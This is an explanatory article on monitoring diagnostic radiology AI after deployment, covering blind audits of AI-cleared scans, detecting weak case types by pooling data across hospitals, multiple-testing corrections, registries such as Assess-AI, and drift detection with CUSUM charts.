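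When abnormalities are rare, the share of cleared X-rays that really are normal can mislead as much as an overall agreement rate. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a sample of 346 chest X-rays in which 99.7% of the AI's negative results were correct, but the AI missed one of the four collapsed lungs.

Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI calls normal. Suppose the AI calls 40% of the 145,063 chest X-rays in the hospital mentioned earlier normal, or about 58,000 a year, and 58 of these show something important. If radiologists reported a random 5%, or 2,900 X-rays, they would find about three of the 58, with a 5% chance of finding none. If they found none, the hospital still couldn't rule out about 70 misses a year. Radiologists would still not have to report the other 95%.

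The audit X-rays should go into the ordinary worklist without a label, so that radiologists don't know the software has cleared them. This would also help radiologists keep their sense of what a normal X-ray looks like. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays may lose that sense, and they suggest giving them some normal ones at random.

The best time to start the audit is before the software works alone. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes a supervised stage in which staff monitor the software's preliminary reports. During this stage, a department could use blind readings to estimate how often the software and clinicians miss the same finding, then decide whether that rate is low enough to stop reading the X-rays the software clears.

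Vasilev and colleagues propose a different safeguard, in which two separate AI products read every X-ray and a radiologist reads it if either finds something. They expect this to eliminate clinically significant errors. The head CT results make that unlikely, since six models all missed the bleeds in 117 scans. Two products would probably miss fewer abnormalities than one product would, but the hospital would still need a random audit to find out how many both had missed.

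Autonomous reporting has also reached breast screening. In September 2026, the German company Vara announced European certification for software that can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist reads each of the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Vara monitors each site's equipment, daily results, cancer detection rate and recall rate. If these move outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading every mammogram at that site.

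These signals could catch a sudden failure, for example after a clinic installs a new mammography machine, but probably not a few missed cancers. Suppose a site screens 10,000 women a year and normally finds 60 cancers. If the software wrongly clears three women with cancer, the site finds 57, but the yearly number often varies by more than that by chance. Some of these women would learn of their cancer only when they felt a lump or came back for the next screening round. Radiologists who reread a random sample of the cleared mammograms would have a chance of finding these cancers sooner.

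## Finding weak case types across hospitals

A random sample can show how many bleeds the software misses, but it rarely contains enough misses to show what they have in common. Suppose a hospital's head CTs show 160 bleeds a year and its software finds 144 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. Eight of the 160 bleeds are at the back of the brain, where the software finds only 70%. If it found those eight as reliably as the others, its overall sensitivity would rise only to 91%. That difference is so small that the hospital could use the software for years without noticing the weakness.

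### The chest drain example

A model can do much worse on some groups of cases than its average suggests, and nobody may notice because the groups aren't labelled in the data. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem hidden stratification.

One of their examples is a research model that was built to detect pneumothorax on chest X-rays from a large public collection. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. In the test set, 80% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax also showed a drain, so doctors had already found and treated most of these cases.

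The researchers measured performance with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model scores a random X-ray with the disease higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, probably because it had learned, in part, to recognise the drain. It did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger and have the most to gain from a warning.

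The three figures are not quite consistent. If each comparison used the same healthy X-rays, the overall AUC would be about 0.91. But the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is large enough to matter whatever the reason. The researchers call the example extreme, and the model was not a commercial product.

### Case types named in advance

A hospital can list the case types it has reason to worry about and measure the AI's performance on each one separately. For head CT, it might define these by the patient's age and sex, the scanner, the site and size of the bleed, and any earlier brain surgery. The hospital can get the scanner and examination number from an event log that records them, and most of the other details from the reports.

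Chavoshi and colleagues did this for a commercial bleed detector, using the radiologists' reports as the standard. Their final analysis covered 48,208 head CTs, 3,136 of which showed a bleed.

| Type of bleed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| All bleeds | 81.5% |
| Acute (fresh) | 86.8% |
| Chronic (old) | 66.8% |
| Larger than 10 mm | 95.9% |
| Small | 75.2% |
| In the tissue of the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain | 78% |

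The detector's sensitivity was 93.6% in the data behind its FDA clearance. Part of the drop to 81.5% could come from the mix of cases, since the same software would score higher on a test set with many large, fresh bleeds. A hospital can't tell how much of the drop this explains unless the vendor publishes its results by size and age of bleed.

Small bleeds were also the main problem in a comparison of four commercial products at a Korean hospital. *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions for intracranial hemorrhage* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the products missed 17% to 35% of small bleeds but none of the large ones. But only 52 of the 436 scans showed a bleed, and only three of those patients had an epidural bleed, between the skull and the brain's outer lining. A product that detects half of all epidural bleeds would have about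 a one-in-eight chance of detecting all three.

Researchers sometimes exclude a weak case type before they measure performance. Chavoshi's team excluded bleeds after surgery, and the Korean team excluded patients with surgical clips, coils or drains in the head. These exclusions make a study cleaner, but University of Wisconsin researchers found that an Aidoc bleed detector did worse in patients with a history of neurosurgery, according to Health Imaging's *Algorithm’s ‘unexpected’ weakness raises larger concerns about AI’s potential in broader populations*. A hospital should keep such patients in its count and report them separately.

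A list also covers only the case types somebody thought to include. Oakden-Rayner's team point out that new treatments can leave unfamiliar marks on images, and that labelling images against a complete list would take too long.

### Grouping cases automatically

A radiologist can instead look through the software's errors for a pattern. Oakden-Rayner's team found the chest drain problem this way, when a radiologist reviewing missed pneumothoraces noticed that many had no drain. The approach depends on someone recognising the pattern, which is difficult if a rare case type contributes only two or three errors.

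Clustering software can do some of this work. A neural network converts each image into a long list of numbers before classifying it, and similar images tend to have similar numbers. The researchers used k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, to sort the X-rays with a pneumothorax into between two and five groups. They ignored groups of 100 or fewer and looked for pairs with very different error rates. In the high-error group, 17% of the X-rays showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. Someone comparing the two groups would probably notice the drains.

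The same method failed on bone and joint X-rays. The model was unusually good at spotting abnormal X-rays that showed metal hardware, but hardware was almost equally common in the high-error group (29%) and the low-error group (26%).

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can fail because developers train networks to ignore image differences that don't matter to the diagnosis. If a scanner setting causes the errors, the network's numbers may barely reflect it. Searching by named case types won't help either if nobody recorded the setting. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that the failures that matter to patients don't always correspond to the details developers have recorded. A hospital should use both searches because each can find errors the other misses.

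Whichever method it uses, the hospital has to group all the bleeds, both those the software found and those it missed. If it looked only at the misses, it might find that most were in patients over 70 and blame age, even though most of the bleeds the software found were also in patients over 70.

### Why eight cases are too few

Once the hospital suspects that the software is weak on bleeds at the back of the brain, it needs enough of these cases to check. In the example, it sees eight a year. The hospital should expect 0.8 misses a year if the software catches 90% of them, and 2.4 if it catches 70%. Suppose staff investigate when they count three or more misses in a year.

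With a miss rate of p, the chance of exactly k misses among n bleeds is C(n,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k bleeds from n. At a miss rate of 30%:

Chance of an alert = 1 − (0.058 + 0.198 + 0.296) = 0.448

The three numbers in brackets are the chances of zero, one and two misses. The hospital would therefore detect the fault in about 45% of years. If the true miss rate were only 10%, it would raise a false alarm in 3.8% of years. Alerting at two misses instead of three would increase detection to 74% but false alarms to 19%.

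Suppose 12 such hospitals use the same version of the software and pool their counts. They have 96 of these bleeds a year and should expect about 10 misses if the software works as advertised, or about 29 if it has the fault. An alert at 16 misses would detect the fault 99.9% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 2.9%. Pooling improves both figures at once, which a single hospital can't do by changing its alert threshold.

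Without pooling, about five of the 12 hospitals would reach three misses in a given year. Each might reasonably attribute this to bad luck, because even with sound software there is a 37% chance that at least one of the 12 would reach three misses.

The calculation assumes that the hospitals know about every miss. If a third of the misses are shared, as in an earlier example, the hospitals would expect to record about 19 instead of 29. Their chance of recording at least 16 would fall to about 83%, so they might need a lower threshold.

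### Testing many case types

Nobody knows in advance that the fault is at the back of the brain, so the hospitals will test other case types too. If they test 40 types, each with 96 bleeds and a true miss rate of 10%, they should expect about one false alarm, with a 69% chance of at least one if the results are independent. The worst of the 40 will typically show about 16 misses, an apparent sensitivity of 83%, even though its true sensitivity is 90%.

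The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% across 40 case types, each test can have a false-alarm rate of no more than 0.125%.

| Cases | Tests | Alert at | False-alarm rate per test | Chance of detecting the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, 8 bleeds | 1 | 3 misses | 3.8% | 45% |
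| Twelve hospitals, 96 bleeds | 1 | 16 misses | 2.9% | 99.9% |
| One hospital, 8 bleeds | 40 | 5 misses | 0.04% | 6% |
| Twelve hospitals, 96 bleeds | 40 | 20 misses | 0.12% | 98% |

A single hospital that corrects for 40 tests can detect almost nothing, but the 12 hospitals together lose very little of their ability to detect weak case types. This is probably the strongest argument for pooling, because a hospital on its own must either test only a few case types or accept frequent false alarms.

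The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Kim, Lee and colleagues used, is less strict. It ranks the results from least to most likely to be chance and relaxes the threshold step by step down the list. With 40 tests, the top result has to meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.125% to count on its own, but if the tenth meets a threshold ten times looser (1.25%), all ten count as findings. The procedure is meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the reported findings on average. That suits a first search, where checking a false alarm takes some experts an afternoon.

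These corrections work less well for automatic grouping. Clustering software searches a huge number of possible groups and reports only a few, so nobody knows how many tests to correct for. The hospitals therefore need to confirm any group it finds on scans that weren't used in the search. Before they do, they should write down exactly what puts a scan in the group and what miss rate would count as a fault.

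Confirmation also works well for case types named in advance. Suppose the hospitals search one year's records for any type with 16 or more misses, then test those types again on the next year's 96 bleeds. The chance that any of the 40 sound types raises an alarm both times is about 3%, while the real fault would almost certainly show up twice. The hospitals can avoid the year's wait by searching half of their existing records and testing on the other half, as long as both halves come from the same software version. They should estimate the size of the fault from the confirmation cases alone, because the search selects types partly for misses that happened by chance and so overstates the fault.

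### A fault in the model or a local one

A pooled count can also make a problem at one hospital look like a general weakness in the software. Suppose the software misses only 10% of posterior bleeds at 11 of the hospitals, or about nine of 88. At the twelfth, a badly configured scanner makes it miss all eight. The total is about 17, enough for an alert, although the software has no general weakness at the back of the brain. The hospitals therefore need to check the count from each hospital too.

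A funnel plot shows each hospital as a point, with its number of cases along the bottom and its miss rate up the side. Curved lines mark the range that chance alone would produce if every hospital shared the group's rate. The lines get closer together as the number of cases grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape. With a group rate of 30% and 95% limits, a hospital with eight bleeds would stay inside the lines with zero to five misses, and one with 96 bleeds would stay inside with 20 to 38. Chance alone can put about one hospital in 20 outside these limits, so many funnel plots add a second, wider pair of lines for deciding when to act.

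A hierarchical model estimates each hospital's rate by combining its own results with those of the group. In a simple version:

Estimated miss rate = (m × group rate + hospital's misses) ÷ (m + hospital's cases)

Here m is the weight given to the group's rate, measured in cases. The model estimates m from how much hospitals differ beyond what chance would explain. If they differ little beyond chance, m is large and every estimate is close to the group's rate.

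If the group rate is 30% and m is 20, a hospital that missed four of eight bleeds has a raw rate of 50% but an estimated rate of 10 ÷ 28, or 36%. A hospital that missed 30 of 60 has the same raw rate, but its estimate is 36 ÷ 80, or 45%, because it has more cases. Pulling estimates towards the group rate in this way keeps small hospitals from filling the top and bottom of every ranking by luck. The same method can pull estimates for rare case types towards the software's average, which reduces false alarms from testing many case types.

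However, the model can make a real local failure look milder than it is. A hospital that missed all eight bleeds would get an estimated miss rate of 50%. If its true miss rate were 30%, the chance of missing all eight would be about one in 15,000, so someone should inspect the scanner regardless of the model's estimate.

Once the hospitals have found a high miss rate, the pattern across sites suggests where to look for the cause.

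| Where the miss rate is high | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| At every hospital with this version, on several makes of scanner | The model | Run another version or product on the same scans |
| On one scanner, or after a change in settings | Scanner or protocol | Rebuild the same scans with other settings, such as thinner slices, and run the software again |
| Where bleeds are smaller or older than elsewhere | Patients | Compare bleeds of the same size and age |
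| Only when staff calculate it from reports | Reporting style | Ask experts to read a sample without seeing the reports |

A high miss rate can have several causes at once. If bleeds at the back of the brain tend to be small, the model may miss them because of their size rather than their location. The hospitals could compare small bleeds at the back with small bleeds elsewhere, although each group would then have fewer cases. If one hospital has a high miss rate because its patients have smaller bleeds, the model is still weak on small bleeds, and that hospital has had more chances to notice.

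Differences in reporting style between hospitals are easy to overlook. Radiologists at one hospital may describe every trace of old blood, while those at another mention it only if it has changed. The same software would then appear to miss more bleeds at the first hospital, even if the patients were the same.

### Assess-AI

ACR, which runs RADPEER, already compares AI results across hospitals through Assess-AI, a registry it introduced in late 2024. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* describes Assess-AI as the first national registry for monitoring AI in daily practice.

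Hospitals send ACR's registry the AI's results, the text of the radiology reports, details of the scans and basic facts about the patients. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model then answers a question about each report, such as whether the radiologist describes an intracranial haemorrhage. ACR calls the answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. The registry compares this answer with the AI's result to calculate a concordance rate, the share of scans on which the two agree. The registry covers 12 findings so far, including pulmonary embolism and pneumothorax, according to ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026).

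Each hospital sees its own concordance rate beside the national rate for the same finding and algorithm. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) gives the example of a scanner software upgrade that lowers concordance. Staff could find the cause by filtering the results by scanner and software version. They could then use a program on the hospital's own computers to view the scan, report and AI result together for each disputed case. The article, whose authors include ACR staff, also advises hospitals to compare performance by patient age and sex and by make of scanner.

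Comparing each hospital with the national rate for the same software detects local faults better than faults in the model. If the software misses bleeds at the back of the brain at every hospital, the national detection rate falls too, and each hospital looks normal beside it. Finding this weakness requires comparing the software's results across case types or against a fixed target.

The concordance rate is also too coarse to reveal weak case types. Going by the earlier example of 10,000 head CTs, a hospital with 160 bleeds a year would scan about 3,400 heads. The fault adds 1.6 misses a year, which lowers concordance by about 0.05 percentage points. A yes-or-no question about haemorrhage doesn't record where the bleed was. But ACR already has the report text, so it could use the language model to extract each bleed's location and calculate sensitivity for each site in the brain.

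The chart that hospitals see looks like a simplified funnel plot, but its limits may be too narrow for small hospitals. The *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic, 2025) describes the limits as a 95% confidence interval for the national rate. With 100,000 scans and a national rate of 95%, that interval would extend only about 0.14 percentage points either way. A hospital with 500 scans could differ from the national rate by nearly two percentage points by chance. If the chart works as described, many small hospitals will fall outside the limits because of this random variation.

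Participation is still low. ACR's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) reports 24 participating facilities, including some of the largest American healthcare organisations. These facilities may use different products for the 12 findings, so the number using the same version of the same bleed detector could be well below the 12 facilities in the example.

ACR has ways to recruit more facilities. Its software for sending data to registries supports more than 2,500 facilities, and the listed fees range from $1,500 to $12,500 by practice size. ACR's *Interest Form* requires participation in the registry for its recognition programme for hospitals that use AI, and 29 organisations were in that programme in 2025. The registry's 24 facilities are fewer than this requirement would suggest, because one organisation can run many facilities. Some organisations may have signed up without yet sending data.

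### The FAMOS study

ACR collects the text of reports centrally, whereas in a federated system each hospital analyses its own data and shares only the totals. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a federated system in a simulation at two NHS trusts in Britain. They ran two commercial AI products on old chest X-rays, 898 at one site and 564 at the other. The X-rays stayed on the hospitals' computers, and a central dashboard displayed the results after an average of 20 seconds.

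The study also examined whether readers agreed more with the AI as they got used to it. Four readers at each site reviewed 180 X-rays over three months, 18 in each of ten sessions, and accepted or rejected the AI's results. At site 1, agreement varied between sessions but did not rise overall. At site 2, it rose by an amount that implies roughly 71% agreement in the first session and 83% in the tenth.

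The rise at site 2 could mean that readers had started to accept results without checking them, or that they had learned when the AI was reliable. The study can't show which, because nobody established what the X-rays showed. The readers also differed between sites. Those at site 1 were mostly experienced reporting radiographers with dedicated time for the task, while those at site 2 were senior trainee radiologists who fitted it around their clinical work. The overall trend at site 2 also hides differences between individuals, since one reader accepted more of the AI's results over time and another accepted fewer. None of the readers crossed the limits on the study's CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations over time.

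FAMOS also looked for unusual images and for changes in how often the AI reported each finding. It used RAD-DINO, a Microsoft model, to describe each X-ray in numbers. The system marked 78 of the 898 X-rays at site 1 as unusual. That count means little, because the researchers set the threshold so that slightly under 10% of the X-rays would exceed it. The useful result is that most of the marked X-rays had real problems, namely poor positioning, implants or artefacts.

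The charts for individual findings produced four signals of change, three for one product and one for the other. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for testing many findings. Even if nothing had changed, 80 charts would produce four false alarms on average.

Both analyses cover only site 1, because FAMOS kept the raw data for 30 days and the researchers tried to extract site 2's data after that. They therefore could not compare the hospitals, as a federated system is supposed to allow, and they recommend storing the data for longer.

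A simulation also leaves out much of what makes monitoring difficult. The readers' decisions affected no patients, and neither vendor updated its product during the study. The researchers used only X-rays with complete records, which hospitals can't do in daily practice. Staff of Newton's Tree, which makes the platform, co-wrote the paper. The study shows that two hospitals can run such a system and share its results, but it did not measure diagnostic accuracy, so it provides no evidence that the system can find a weak case type.

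### Shared definitions

Hospitals can combine their counts of misses only if they define case types the same way. "The back of the brain" could mean the occipital lobes or the posterior fossa, the space below them that holds the cerebellum and brainstem. Suppose half of the 96 bleeds in the pooled example were elsewhere in the brain, where the software misses only 10% of bleeds. The expected number of misses would fall from 29 to 19, and the fault would again be harder to detect.

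Published studies don't agree on simple terms either. Chavoshi's team separated small bleeds from large ones at a length of 10 mm, while Kim, Lee and colleagues used volume. Their results for small bleeds point in the same direction, but nobody can combine the counts without remeasuring the bleeds on the scans.

ACR bases the details that Assess-AI collects on its own Define-AI use cases, which are written descriptions of AI tasks. ACR's *About Assess-AI* lists the equipment manufacturer and the number of detectors in a CT scanner among these details. A similar standard for lesions could require the location from a fixed list, the longest diameter in millimetres and whether the patient had had surgery. Hospitals should store the measurement rather than a label such as "small", so that they can later change the cutoff without measuring the lesions again.

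### Privacy and access to the comparisons

In the pooled example, each hospital would send only the number of bleeds for each case type and the number that the software missed. Even so, a small count can sometimes identify a patient. If a rural hospital reports one bleed in a child after brain surgery, local people may know who it was. Public statistics often hide counts below five or ten for this reason, but hiding them before pooling would remove most of the data on rare case types. It is better to let a trusted organisation add up the exact numbers and publish only the totals.

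Automatic grouping needs more information, because the software has to compare individual images. One hospital could find the groups and send the other hospitals its rule for sorting images. The others could then run it on their own scans and return the counts, which would also test the finding on new cases.

In Assess-AI, hospitals can't see the results of hospitals in other organisations. This makes it easier for a hospital to join, since competitors and newspapers can't use its disagreement rate against it. Ranking hospitals by this rate would also be unfair, because the rate depends on a hospital's patients and reporting habits as well as its software.

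If a bleed detector is weak at the back of the brain at all 12 hospitals, the finding counts against the product rather than any hospital, and thousands of other patients may be at risk. Assess-AI's national dashboard combines the results of all vendors, so a hospital choosing between two bleed detectors can't use it to see which one misses more of a particular kind of bleed.

Vendors need these results to correct their software, and ACR's *Assess-AI* page says the registry will help developers improve later versions. But a vendor also has a commercial reason not to disclose a weakness until it has a new version to sell. This could become an issue for the Diagnostic AI Consortium, which 12 American health systems formed with Aidoc in August 2026. Together the health systems treat nearly 20 million patients a year, and Aidoc (2026) says they will measure the effects of diagnostic AI across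 their sites. A group that large could detect weaknesses far rarer than the one in the example. To be useful to hospitals outside the group, it would have to publish results by product and case type, including any that are bad for Aidoc.

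## Detecting change over time and acting on a signal

Pooled records can show which bleeds a detector misses this year, but it may miss different ones next year because hospitals replace scanners, vendors update software, and the mix of patients changes. Drift is a change over time in the input data, the patients or the AI's performance. A hospital can automatically count an AI's runs, inputs and outputs, so it can notice some kinds of drift within days. A fall in accuracy takes longer to detect, because somebody has to find out which condition, if any, each patient had.

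| What changes | What to count | How soon it shows | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI stops running | Runs of each tool, per day or week | Days | Whether earlier results were right |
| Its inputs change | Scanner models, slice thickness, patients' ages | Days to weeks | Whether the change affects the results |
| Its outputs change | Share of scans flagged, average score | Days to weeks | Whether the patients or the AI changed |
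| Its accuracy changes | Errors against pathology, follow-up or expert review | Months or longer | The cause |

### Runs that fell to zero

Few hospitals have published detailed accounts of monitoring AI in daily use. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring at Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that has put 17 of its own imaging algorithms into practice, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Mayo began monitoring them in earnest in spring 2024. Before that, radiologists often had to point out that results were missing, and their reports had to wait.

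Staff now receive a weekly email with the number of runs of each algorithm. The number fell to zero for two algorithms, one of which maps nerve pathways in the brain from MRI scans. Mayo's routing software selected scans for it by their series description, a text label attached to each stack of images. Staff asked the MRI technologists and learned that the description had changed, so the software no longer selected the scans. IT staff ran the algorithm on request until they corrected the routing rules.

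The other algorithm outlined the prostate for radiotherapy planning. Its scans still had the expected labels, but a change to the hospital's computer systems had stopped them from reaching it. Staff asked the person who had requested the algorithm and learned that a different model was already available, so they retired the old one.

These failures would have been easy to miss in a total of all runs. The nerve-pathway algorithm averages 29 runs a week, about 0.3% of the runs at Mayo, while one that measures body composition accounts for almost 80%. Each tool therefore needs its own count. Even then, a week with no runs is weaker evidence of a failure if the tool is rarely used. An algorithm that averages three runs a week will have two or three such weeks a year by chance.

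A partial failure is harder to see. If a label changes on only one of four scanners, weekly runs fall from 29 to about 22, which is within the normal variation. A better measure is the share of each scanner's eligible scans that received a result.

Users can also cause an unusual count. Mayo noticed a jump in the number of times people accepted or rejected the body composition results, and traced it to one new user who had wanted a different algorithm's results and clicked on the wrong ones. The AI was working normally, but these clicks allow results into patients' records, so Mayo improved its training materials.

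### Changes in inputs and outputs

A third Mayo algorithm outlines arteries in the neck and brain so that specialists can prepare 3D images. The monthly rate at which it crashed rose through much of 2024, although the running average stayed below 5%. Specialists filed tickets for many of the crashes, but each case looked different.

At the annual review, staff compared the failed scans with the successful ones. Many failures came from new photon-counting CT scanners, which can produce much finer images. The algorithm worked on some scans from these scanners but failed on very large images and very thin slices. Mayo stopped sending it images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and started work on a new model.

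The failures had slowed the work, because specialists typically took 19 minutes with the AI's outline and 44 minutes without it. The software often ran for more than an hour on the large images before failing, which was longer than a specialist needed to do the job by hand.

Mayo's system now sends an alert when a scanner model appears for the first time or a setting goes outside its usual range. Most of these changes will be harmless, because the software often handles images from a new scanner well. An alert is still a reason to check the next few dozen results.

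In these cases the AI produced nothing, which somebody eventually notices. An AI that keeps running while its results change is more dangerous. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site where a software upgrade to the mammography system changed the contrast and processing of the images. The AI had not changed, but its recall rate, the share of women it marked for further tests, tripled to nearly 50%. The site set a new threshold for the upgraded system, which brought the recall rate back to the expected level while the AI still caught most cancers.

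A daily count of the AI's recalls would have revealed the problem without anyone knowing which women had cancer. If the site screened 50 women a day, the count would have risen from about eight to 25, and staff could have seen the change by evening. A list of AI versions would not have included the upgrade, because it was to the X-ray equipment. Hospitals should therefore record changes to scanners and image processing in the same place as changes to the AI.

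The output rate can also stay the same while accuracy falls. If software misses ten more bleeds and raises ten more false alarms, it flags as many scans as before. Similarly, Mayo's published examples concern runs, clicks, crashes and user feedback, and in none of them did monitoring catch a fall in diagnostic accuracy.

### The CUSUM chart

Disagreement between the AI and the report is the quickest stand-in for accuracy. In an example from the Royal College of Radiologists, disagreement about pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, which could prompt a review of the cases and closer monitoring. But if audits are three months apart and the change comes just after one, the department won't see it for nearly three months.

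A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart is updated after every examination. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. It keeps a running score:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + w(t))

S(t) is the score after examination t, starting from zero, and w(t) is the weight of that examination. The weight compares how likely the result would be if the rate had risen to 8% with how likely it would be at the old 3%:

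Disagreement: w = ln(0.08 ÷ 0.03) = 0.98

Agreement: w = ln(0.92 ÷ 0.97) = −0.05

Each disagreement therefore adds about 0.98 to the score and each agreement subtracts about 0.05. The department investigates when the score passes a threshold, such as 4. Four disagreements in a row bring it to 3.92, so at least five are needed to trigger an alarm.

At the old rate of 3%, the score falls by an average of 0.022 per examination and stays near zero. At 8%, it rises by an average of 0.08 × 0.98 − 0.92 × 0.053, or about 0.030, per examination and reaches 4 after roughly 130 examinations.

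The formula never lets the score go below zero. Without this rule, 1,000 X-rays at the normal rate would take the score to about −22. If the software then went wrong, the score would take more than 700 X-rays to get back to zero.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay in detecting a change. The figures below are approximate and assume that examinations are independent.

| Threshold | Examinations needed to detect a rise to 8% | Examinations between false alarms |
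|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 130 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 170 | 9,100 |

Raising the threshold by one adds about 34 examinations to the delay but roughly triples the time between false alarms. In a department with 10,000 of these X-rays a year, a threshold of 4 would detect the rise in about five days and cause three false alarms a year. A threshold of 5 would take about a day longer and cause only one false alarm a year. A hospital with 1,500 X-rays a year would take nearly five weeks to detect the rise even at a threshold of 4, but would have a false alarm only about every two years.

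The chart works best for the change it was designed to detect. If disagreement rises only to 5%, the score drifts neither up nor down, and an alarm takes about 400 examinations on average. A department whose normal rate is 5% would therefore get a false alarm about every 400 examinations if it used the college's starting rate of 3%, so it should take the starting rate from its own records.

### When disagreement stays the same

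A flat chart doesn't prove that the software is as accurate as before. Suppose a department reads 10,000 X-rays a year and its radiologists never reject a correct AI result:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI results | 400 | 600 |
| Corrected by radiologists | 300 | 300 |
| Disagreement rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong reports | 100 | 300 |

A CUSUM chart of radiologists' corrections can miss a rise in AI errors. If the software makes 50% more errors, but radiologists have come to follow it and correct only half of them instead of three-quarters, the number of corrections stays the same and the chart doesn't move, even though the number of wrong reports triples.

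According to the college's guidance, a department looking only for change over time may not need experts to decide who was right, provided it applies its method consistently. This saves a lot of work and is reasonable for a quick warning. In the example, though, the radiologists' behaviour differs between the two years while the department's method stays the same. The department also needs to take a small random sample of agreements at regular intervals and have it read blind, to find out whether shared errors are increasing.

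Disagreement on the chart can also rise while the AI is working as before, for example because a new group of radiologists distrusts the software or a new report template changes the wording.

### The argument for formal tests

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that most monitoring of clinical AI is manual, sporadic and too late. It cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. It recommends that hospitals and developers replace informal judgement with hypothesis tests, whose error rates are known in advance.

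Their procedure starts with the data. A test compares patients and images from before deployment with those from after it, and asks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. If it is, a further test asks whether performance has fallen:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ is the old performance, M₁ is the new performance, and τ is the largest drop that the hospital will tolerate. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that performance has fallen by no more than τ, and the hospital acts if the evidence is strong enough to reject it. A variant compares M₁ with a fixed minimum instead of M₀. If performance has fallen, the hospital finally looks for the patients most affected.

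Dolin and colleagues also propose a test for changes in where errors occur. It labels each prediction right or wrong and checks whether the distribution of those labels across types of patient has changed. This could reveal that a detector has become worse on one scanner and better on another, which an average would hide.

The paper considers three alternatives. Software that keeps learning from new cases can adapt quickly, but it needs a steady supply of correct diagnoses, and investigators can't easily tell which version made a mistake. Bayesian change-point detection estimates when a change happened, but it requires prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Conformal methods detect new cases that differ from earlier ones, but they can be slow to react, and they assume that the order of cases carries no information, which is rarely true in a hospital.

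These criticisms are fair, but formal tests have a serious problem too. As the paper acknowledges, they need correct diagnoses, and hospitals have few. Suppose a bleed detector used to find 90% of bleeds and now finds 80%, and the hospital tolerates a drop of five percentage points. Even if the 90% figure is exact, the hospital needs about 340 bleeds to have an 80% chance of showing that the drop exceeds its tolerance. A hospital with 160 bleeds a year would wait more than two years. If it tolerated no drop, it would need about 70 bleeds, or about five months.

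H₀ assumes that the software is still good enough until the evidence shows otherwise, so a small hospital will usually fail to reject it. That result does not show that performance is stable, although Dolin and colleagues say the test is useful for demonstrating sustained performance. To demonstrate stability, the hospital would have to reverse the test, so that H₀ assumes performance has dropped by more than τ and the hospital needs evidence to reject it.

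Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A hospital that tests every month with a 5% false-alarm rate on each test has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The paper mentions methods that correct for this, and a CUSUM chart allows for it through its threshold. In practice, formal tests and good charts differ less than the paper's title suggests. Mayo uses control charts to notice a problem and statistical tests to look for its cause.

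### What to do after an alarm

Suppose the CUSUM chart for pneumothorax software raises an alarm. The person named to monitor the department's AI should have the authority to restrict the software the same day, because a committee may not meet for weeks. This person first checks whether anything has changed recently, such as a scanner, an AI version, a routing rule or a report template. Under the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance, they also report regularly to the clinical director.

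The next step is to review the disagreements. At a rate of 8%, the last 130 X-rays will include about ten, so this takes an hour or two. For each one, the reviewer can use an event log to see what the AI showed at the time. To find out whether the result changed anyone's decision, they usually need to talk to the radiologist or emergency doctor, preferably within days, while the doctor still remembers the case.

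Suppose seven of the ten disagreements are collapsed lungs that the software missed on X-rays from a new portable machine. Radiologists found all seven, so those patients have correct reports. The patients at risk are those whose collapsed lung both the software and the radiologist missed, because these cases don't appear among the disagreements. The department therefore has to search its log for every X-ray taken on the machine since it was installed, not just since the alarm. If there are 400, rereading them at three minutes each takes 20 hours. Staff can start with patients who have not had another chest X-ray since.

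The department also has to decide what to do with the software in the meantime.

| Response | When it fits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the readers | Errors are few and easy to recognise | People forget, and new staff never saw the warning |
| Change the threshold | Scores have shifted but still separate sick from healthy patients | Fewer misses mean more false alarms, and the vendor may have to make the change |
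| Restrict its use | Errors come from one scanner or type of patient | Those patients lose any benefit |
| Suspend it | Errors are serious and the cause is unknown | All patients lose any benefit |

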